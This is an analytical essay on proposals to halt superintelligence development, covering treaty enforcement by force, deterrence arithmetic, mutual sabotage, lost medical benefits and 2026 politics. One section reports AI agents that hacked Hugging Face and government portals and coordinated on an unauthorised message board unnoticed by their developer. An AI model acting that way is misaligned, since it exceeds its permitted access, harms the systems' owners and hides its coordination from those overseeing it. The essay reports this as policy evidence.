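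Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* shows how the press read this. Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, but he did not propose a nuclear attack. In notes added over the next two days, he explained that he meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other country's retaliation. He also agreed with critics that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and called a threat against non-signatories "extraordinary".

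In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats tell North Korea that the United States and China are terrified, and that the data centre would be destroyed with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept the risk. He rejects violence by individuals, noting that an attack on one AI company would leave the others running.

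PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt, also treats force as a last resort. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, it writes that economic sanctions may be enough to punish countries that break a treaty, but that "military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases".

### The steps before an attack

Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets out a dispute process. A government that suspects another member of cheating notifies that member, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues wanted a faster process because AI changes quickly.

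If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can take the dispute to the council and request a challenge inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

These actions, defined in Article XII, include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them when there is "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is breaking its rules in order to develop superintelligence, or is about to. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

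The attack must be "necessary and proportionate". The attacker may not annex territory or use the attack as a pretext for overthrowing a government. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the danger has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions.

The council can recommend an attack, but Article XII lets a single member attack without asking the council first. The council reviews the attack afterwards and can penalise the attacker if the attack was unjustified. Scher and colleagues hope the council's process is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling. They concede that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires.

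### How a threat could keep the peace

A threat deters a leader who expects to lose more by defying it than by giving in. Let G be what the leader hopes to gain from a project that survives, L the loss from an attack, and s the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack. The project looks worthwhile only if (1 − s)G is greater than sL, so the threat works if s is greater than G ÷ (G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, the leader has to think an attack more likely than not. If the leader expects the gain from superintelligence to be nine times the loss from an attack, s has to be above 90 per cent.

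Yudkowsky wants governments to state the threat of force plainly, because vague warnings are unlikely to make anyone certain that it would be carried out. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for willingness to back down. Scher and colleagues spell out the threat for similar reasons, although arms agreements often leave such threats unstated.

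The threat must also be believable. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a leader who did not understand the danger would probably hesitate to defy a frightened coalition of great powers. The threat matters most when the coalition's leaders are convinced of the danger and the leader they are threatening is not. That leader may well doubt that anyone would risk a war over a data centre, and may defy the coalition because the threat looks like a bluff.

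A long halt would give leaders many chances to misjudge each other. If some government seriously considered defying the halt every five years, the threat of force stopped nine in ten of them, and one in ten of the strikes on the rest led to a major war, each occasion would carry a 1 per cent risk of war. Over fifty years the risk would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show that deterrence has to be extremely reliable if a halt is to last for decades. An alignment pessimist could accept a 10 per cent risk of war to avoid near-certain extinction, but the choice would be much harder for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent.

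### What bombing achieved in Iraq

Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent for attacking a country outside an agreement. He argues that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

The strike destroyed the Osirak reactor, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But Saddam Hussein then put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium. Foreign intelligence agencies missed much of this programme, and international inspectors uncovered and dismantled it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Bombing can close one route to a weapon, but in this case it may also have made Iraq more determined to find another. The strike is also a poor legal precedent, because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it.

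Bombing a data centre might have a more lasting effect, because so few factories make advanced AI chips that a country cut off from them would struggle to replace its losses. However, the attack would not destroy copies of models stored elsewhere or erase what researchers had learned. The government would probably hide its next project better and might expel any inspectors. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

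### Countries too strong to attack

Anthropic has said that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily stopping frontier AI. In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project, Milton Mueller's research group at Georgia Tech, objected that even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, other governments could not impose an agreement to halt on "recalcitrant governments of sufficient size and power".

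The draft's penalties would be of little use against the United States or China. Either could veto action by the Security Council, and each is so important to world trade that sanctions would also hurt the countries imposing them. An air strike on either could start a nuclear war.

Yudkowsky accepts the logic of threatening even a major nuclear power. In his notes on the TIME article, he argues that if Britain, the United States and China thought a Russian data centre might kill everyone, they would not let Russia finish it, even if Russia was certain to retaliate with nuclear weapons. That makes sense if they are almost sure the data centre would cause extinction, but if they think the chance is only 10 per cent, accepting certain nuclear retaliation would be a terrible choice, and Russia would know that.

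Governments might find a less violent way to pressure a great power. The treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It relies on threats like those in Article XII, but its annotations mention alternatives. The United States and China could install shutdown switches in each other's data centres, much as Plan A suggests. New chips could also require regular approval from several countries, so they would soon stop working in a country that left the agreement. Either method could punish a nuclear power without a military strike, though neither would affect chips a government had hidden beforehand.

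The Soviet Union and the United States had reason to keep their nuclear treaties partly because each could respond to cheating by building more weapons of its own. Arms control between them did not depend on either being able to punish the other by force. Similarly, the main penalty for a Chinese or American violation would be the end of the halt. IGP is right that force could not hold the two countries to an agreement, but they might keep it anyway if both feared superintelligence enough.

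IGP doubts they would even sign. It once promoted a neutral international organisation to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found it easier to work out what to do than to persuade rival states to commit to it.

### Acting on a mistake

A government could also attack a country that was not building anything dangerous. Secret AI projects would probably be rare, so even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. If two out of 2,000 suspicious buildings contained such a project, and analysts found both but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, they would flag about 22 buildings, of which about 20 would be false alarms.

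Challenge inspections could clear the other 20, but the council might not agree to call for them, and a country outside the agreement could refuse them. The accuser would then have to rely on its own intelligence.

The accuser might also feel it could not wait. In the five days the draft allows for an explanation, a data centre with 20,000 H100s could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than eight times the limit on a training run. Companies had already trained models on that scale by 2025, which makes this less alarming for now, but as training methods improve, five days of computing could produce a much more dangerous model. A government that wanted to attack early could also base a legal argument on the draft's broad definition of an attempt to build superintelligence.

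Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox, in which the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The precedent is awkward because American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of chemical weapons in 1991. The attack also made this harder to find out, since the inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

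By March 2003 inspectors were back in Iraq and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, relying partly on mistaken intelligence. Better inspections would reduce false alarms, but they cannot protect a country from a stronger one that trusts its own intelligence over the inspectors' findings. Article XII lets the government planning an attack decide which evidence to trust.

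### Who would decide

Article XII would give all members the same right to attack, but few have the forces to use it. Brazil could do little about an American data centre that it considered dangerous, whereas the United States could easily destroy a Brazilian one. Countries outside the agreement would face the same threat without a say in the agreement's terms.

The council's review offers limited protection. Because of the consensus rule, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. In the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, a majority of the council could rule against an attacker, and the council would report on every attack to all members. That is a better check on the great powers, but the review would still come after the attack.

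Supporters can reply that powerful countries already attack projects they fear. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, though no treaty permitted it. A treaty with written conditions for using force would at least give other countries a standard for judging the attacker. Yudkowsky points out that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship, although some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought one would be necessary.

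These replies show that governments already have the power to attack. Article XII would make that power easier to use, because members would promise in advance not to treat certain attacks as aggression. The draft could reduce the danger by requiring a council majority to approve any attack except in an emergency. But governments might disagree about what counts as an emergency, and a divided council might fail to stop a real project in time.

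### Sabotage without a treaty

MIRI's mutual sabotage scenario resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. The idea, named after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, is that a state trying to dominate the world through AI could expect rivals to sabotage its project, first covertly and eventually, if necessary, by attacking its data centres.

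MIRI considers this more likely than an agreed halt to lead to war. Without an agreement, each government might have to judge its rivals' progress without inspectors, and governments might disagree about which projects were acceptable. Attacks that the draft treats as a last resort, such as hacking a project or tampering with its models, could become routine, and any of them might provoke retaliation. MIRI adds that countries might still build dangerous AI for economic reasons, even if they stopped competing for military dominance.

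MIRI suggests that agreements on monitoring could make mutual sabotage safer. It cites as examples the START treaties on nuclear weapons and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the great powers' battleships. The more such agreements governments made, the less mutual sabotage would differ from a halt.

The halt's advantage over mutual sabotage is greatest between countries that have joined, because they can inspect each other and settle disputes before anyone attacks. The halt would work much like mutual sabotage towards countries that haven't joined. It could give governments more reasons to attack, because it would forbid even frontier AI that a country wanted only for its economy.

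MIRI's low rating for the risk of war under a halt is therefore reasonable if the United States, China and nearly every other country join and comply. If a major power stayed out, a medium rating would be fairer. Given MIRI's ratings for the other options, the halt would then tie with light regulation on the risk of war and still do better than a US national project or mutual sabotage.

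## When the ranking of dangers matters again

In Barnett and Scher's original ratings, a halt is best or tied for best however the dangers are ranked. But those ratings are for a halt that works, and they leave out what people would lose by waiting. If a halt might fail, if those losses count, or if governments have to settle for something less, two people who agree on all the facts can still want different policies because they fear different dangers.

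### What existing models can still do

MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that today's frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", which presumably means they could not take over the world.

They can still do a good deal of harm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. Görgen's critical commentary, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), lists other intrusions by OpenAI's agents. One broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Others accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission,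 and OpenAI did not notice until outside researchers found out.

A halt that began the next day would have left all these models in use. It might still have made them safer by removing some of the pressure to hurry. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the July attack, that nobody was monitoring new models adequately during tests. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

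In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet, from the danger of having a model in use, which adds up month by month. A pause stops only the first danger. Gan points out that the extra time is valuable only if safety research during it improves protection. Suppose, for example, that the models in use when a halt begins have a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each month. The chance of a catastrophe over ten years is then 1 − e^(−0.24), or about 21 per cent. If safety research halves the monthly chance every two years, the ten-year total falls to about 6.5 per cent.

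Even alignment pessimists mostly expect an AI takeover to come from future systems, so someone who mainly fears losing control of AI can accept leaving today's models in use. Someone who mainly fears terrorists or hackers has more reason to want the most capable of today's models withdrawn too, even though this would give up more of AI's benefits.

Someone who mainly fears war may think a halt addresses the wrong problem, since armies could go on using existing AI to choose targets and steer drones. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute reports that Secretary-General António Guterres warned against killer robots at the United Nations in September. Later that month, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York urged governments to begin negotiations in November for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A halt would not replace such a treaty, and the two might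 compete for diplomats' time.

### If the attempt fails

Governments might refuse to sign an agreement, or sign it and cheat, or keep it for a few years and then abandon it. Let A be the risk of catastrophe if nobody attempts a halt, H the risk under a successful halt, F the risk after a failed attempt, and p the chance of success. An attempt leaves a total risk of pH + (1 − p)F. If F is greater than A, the attempt reduces the risk only if

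p(A − H) > (1 − p)(F − A), or p > (F − A) ÷ (F − H).

For illustration only, suppose A is 30 per cent, H is 5 per cent and F is 40 per cent. Success removes 25 percentage points of risk and failure adds 10, so p has to be above 10 ÷ 35, or about 29 per cent. If failure added no risk, any chance of success would be enough, leaving aside the attempt's other drawbacks.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Governments might exempt their own security agencies, so that AI development moves into the military, where there is less oversight and more danger of a coup. Signatories might accuse each other of cheating and end up in a conflict. The campaign might convince governments that AI is worth racing for. If nobody listened and no catastrophe followed, people might take the next warning less seriously. Bostrom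 also mentions that a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by making governments more willing to fund safety research.

Several of these failures would add more to the risk of war or lock-in than to the risk of losing control. The table below divides the illustrative totals among the four dangers. The last column gives the chance of success that would justify an attempt for someone who cared only about that danger.

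| Danger | No attempt (A) | Successful halt (H) | Failed attempt (F) | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss of control | 15% | 1% | 16% | 7% |
| Misuse | 5% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| War | 5% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Lock-in | 5% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| All four | 30% | 5% | 40% | 29% |

If an attempt had a 40 per cent chance of success, someone who cared only about loss of control should support it, and someone who cared only about war or lock-in should oppose it, even though they agree on every number in the table.

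An agreement may also become harder to keep as it gets older. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival countries that pause while their stock of chips keeps growing. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the point where the leader stopped. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have more chips. The leader would then have less time to detect cheating and respond, so deterrence would take more monitoring. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months.

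The exact dates mean little, since they depend on how much each country values survival and power, and Gan says there is no evidence to base those estimates on. But an agreement that lets chips accumulate, as Plan A does, would probably become more fragile. MIRI's limits on chip production would slow this down.

The benefit of success is just as uncertain. In the same model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 27 per cent if they first pause together for a year, and 7 per cent if they pause for two. These figures apply if the danger ends everywhere once one country has safely built AI that surpasses human experts, perhaps because that country then intervenes to protect the rest of the world. If each country must get through the dangerous period alone, the two-year pause leaves the risk at 79 per cent. Someone who ranks lock-in as the greatest danger will take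 little comfort from the lower figures, because a country able to make other countries' AI safe might also be able to rule them.

### What people would lose by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom therefore compares the decision about building superintelligence to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who must choose whether to risk surgery. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

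His calculation covers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Suppose building superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone at once. Compared with never building it, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the medical gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, x would have to be below 33 per cent.

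Governments could also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Each year of delay exposes the average person to about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the cures arrive. If research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth each year, a year's wait is worth it when the risk is 50 per cent, because it removes about five percentage points, but not when the risk is 10 per cent, because it removes only one. By Bostrom's formula, the break-even risk is about 19 per cent. The best delay is therefore about eight months from a starting risk of 20 per cent, a little over nine years from 50 per cent, and about 15 years from 95 per cent.

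So even someone nearly as worried as the pessimists might want superintelligence within a couple of decades, though in this example they would be accepting a 19 per cent chance that it kills everyone. In the simple model, never building superintelligence is best only when the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, which is fairly close to what some pessimists believe.

Bostrom also thinks that a pause would do the most good late, once developers have a powerful system but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MIRI wants to stop much earlier, before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research. In his calculations, Bostrom places the danger at the moment of launch, which assumes that the finished system is safe to study before then. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against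 that assumption, since it happened during a test.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose interests were central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay of a few decades would only postpone them. Häggström also thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly objected that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a social planner and ignores what the patient wants.

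In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this view of ethics all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments care much more about living citizens than about people who might exist in thousands of years. That is true, but most people also care what happens to their children and to humanity after their own deaths, which makes a 19 per cent risk of extinction look much worse than it does in his model.

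Another commenter pointed out that death is not the worst outcome. If powerful people aligned a superintelligence to themselves, everyone else might end up in servitude with no escape. We can add this to Bostrom's simple calculation. Let y be the chance of such an outcome, and suppose that 1,400 years of servitude is as bad as 1,400 years of freedom is good. Building superintelligence is then worthwhile only if x + 2y is below about 97 per cent. If y is 30 per cent, x has to be below 37 per cent. Whether the calculation favours speed therefore depends on how much someone fears lock-in. Someone else replied that rulers with machines to do all the work would have no economic reason to keep servants, though some might enjoy the power for its own sake.

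Lost benefits also change the comparison between a halt and light regulation. Suppose we add a fifth column to Barnett and Scher's table, with lost benefits rated high under a halt and low under light regulation. Let b be the weight on benefits, and c, m and w the weights on loss of control, misuse and war. Scored from 1 to 3 as before, light regulation does better than the halt if b is greater than c + m + w/2. Lock-in doesn't affect the result because it has the same rating under both policies. Someone who divides ten points of weight by giving six to benefits and one to each danger would choose light regulation over the halt. A pessimist who gives seven to loss of control would not, since at most three points remain for benefits.

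How much weight people give to the benefits may vary with their age and health. An old person with a serious illness has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Better medicine would narrow this gap. Bostrom gives the example of treatments that cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years would now. Supporters of a halt therefore have a good reason to protect the medical exceptions in MIRI's draft.

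### Who decides that it is safe to resume

A coalition can start a halt without agreeing on why it is necessary, but its members will have different conditions for ending it. A government that fears misalignment will wait for proof that alignment methods work. One that fears lock-in will want institutions that can stop anyone from monopolising a superintelligence, and one that fears terrorism will want defences against engineered viruses.

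Suppose each of these three conditions has an independent 60 per cent chance of being met within 20 years. The chance of all three being met is then about 22 per cent, and of at least one, about 94 per cent. The halt will probably last longer than 20 years if every member can insist on its own condition, but if one condition is enough, development could resume while two of the dangers are as bad as ever.

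Waiting can also become a habit. Bostrom compares governments to a swimmer who keeps deciding not to enter the cold water just yet. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to leave the risk to its successors. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a single international body with wide discretion might have no competitors.

### The prospects of a halt in late 2026

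Calls for slower AI development became much more common in 2026, but few people with the power to stop development asked for a halt. Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June and said it would require all the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think Anthropic was making "a genuine call to slow down".

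In September, the biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, which fell short of a halt but had some substance. OpenAI promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access, and ABC News reported that OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety. But within days, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) showed that some others in the industry disagreed.

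AI featured prominently at the United Nations General Assembly later that month. According to Aguirre, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, all of which are compatible with continued development. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

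Even Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, mostly asked for national measures. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and shut unsafe ones out of its market. He called for a halt only to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

At the White House on 29 September, AI executives and Trump signed an accord that they called "morally binding". According to Görgen, it recommends internal controls and outside auditors, but the auditors' reports would go to a committee of each company's own board. No public authority would receive them or punish a company that ignored the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "consequences" but did not say what they would be.

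The accord falls far short of an enforced halt, and it may make one less likely by letting politicians claim they have already acted. Stricter national laws are more realistic, since Congress can regulate American companies, but an international halt would need an American president willing to negotiate one. With Trump opposed, MIRI's plan for a coalition led by the United States and China has little chance in the near future. Attitudes could change quickly after a worse accident, as they did between June and September.

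If the chance of success over the next few years is one in ten, an attempt passes the test in the table above for someone who cares only about loss of control or misuse, but not for someone who gives all four dangers equal weight. But the most likely failure at present is that governments never sign an agreement. That would probably do less harm than the collapse of an agreement they had come to rely on, so the break-even chance for campaigning may be well below 29 per cent.

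### Choosing a second-best policy

While a halt is out of reach, its supporters have to decide which partial measures to ask for. Amodei has ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. The easiest agreement would mainly reduce misuse. Someone who ranks loss of control or lock-in as the greatest danger needs the speed limit, which is much less likely to happen soon.

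Some measures need no agreement with other countries. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that independent assessors could estimate how much existential risk each company is creating, and that the government could cap it at, for example, 1 per cent a month. If the risk is as high as the group fears, such a cap would be a great improvement on a race, but it is still high. A company that stayed at the cap for 18 months would create a risk of about 17 per cent. Three such companies would together create a risk of about 42 per cent, if their risks were independent. The easiest way to lower the total would be to allow fewer companies, but people who fear concentrated power want to avoid that.

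A cap in one country can also increase the world's total risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, this happens when the leading country caps its monthly risk but its rival keeps racing. The leader becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but the cap delays it mostly near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up at a high level of capability. Rules that reserve some of each company's compute for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly.

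In the same model, a complete 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 29 per cent risk of catastrophe, almost as low as the 27 per cent after a joint pause of the same length. The leader starts only six months ahead, but its rival needs a year to catch up because most of the rival's progress comes from copying. Bostrom also likes this kind of pause because it requires no global enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the present lead is only a few months and that nobody is sure who holds it.

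For someone who fears only loss of control, an American pause might therefore be nearly as good as a treaty. Someone who fears a Chinese dictatorship more would object that the United States had used up its whole lead and got nothing in return.

| Partial measure | Danger it mainly reduces | Danger it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country pauses alone | Loss of control | Lock-in by a rival |
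| National moratorium that exempts the military | Misuse of civilian AI | War and lock-in |
| Ban on downloadable models | Misuse | Lock-in |
| Risk cap for each company | Loss of control at home | Loss of control abroad |
| Agreement not to use AI for biological weapons | Misuse | None obvious |

Most of these measures force a choice between dangers, but the agreement on biological weapons does not. Amodei also thinks it is the most feasible, so people who disagree about everything else could start there. But it would do very little for people who mainly fear losing control of AI, and they might reasonably hold out for more.
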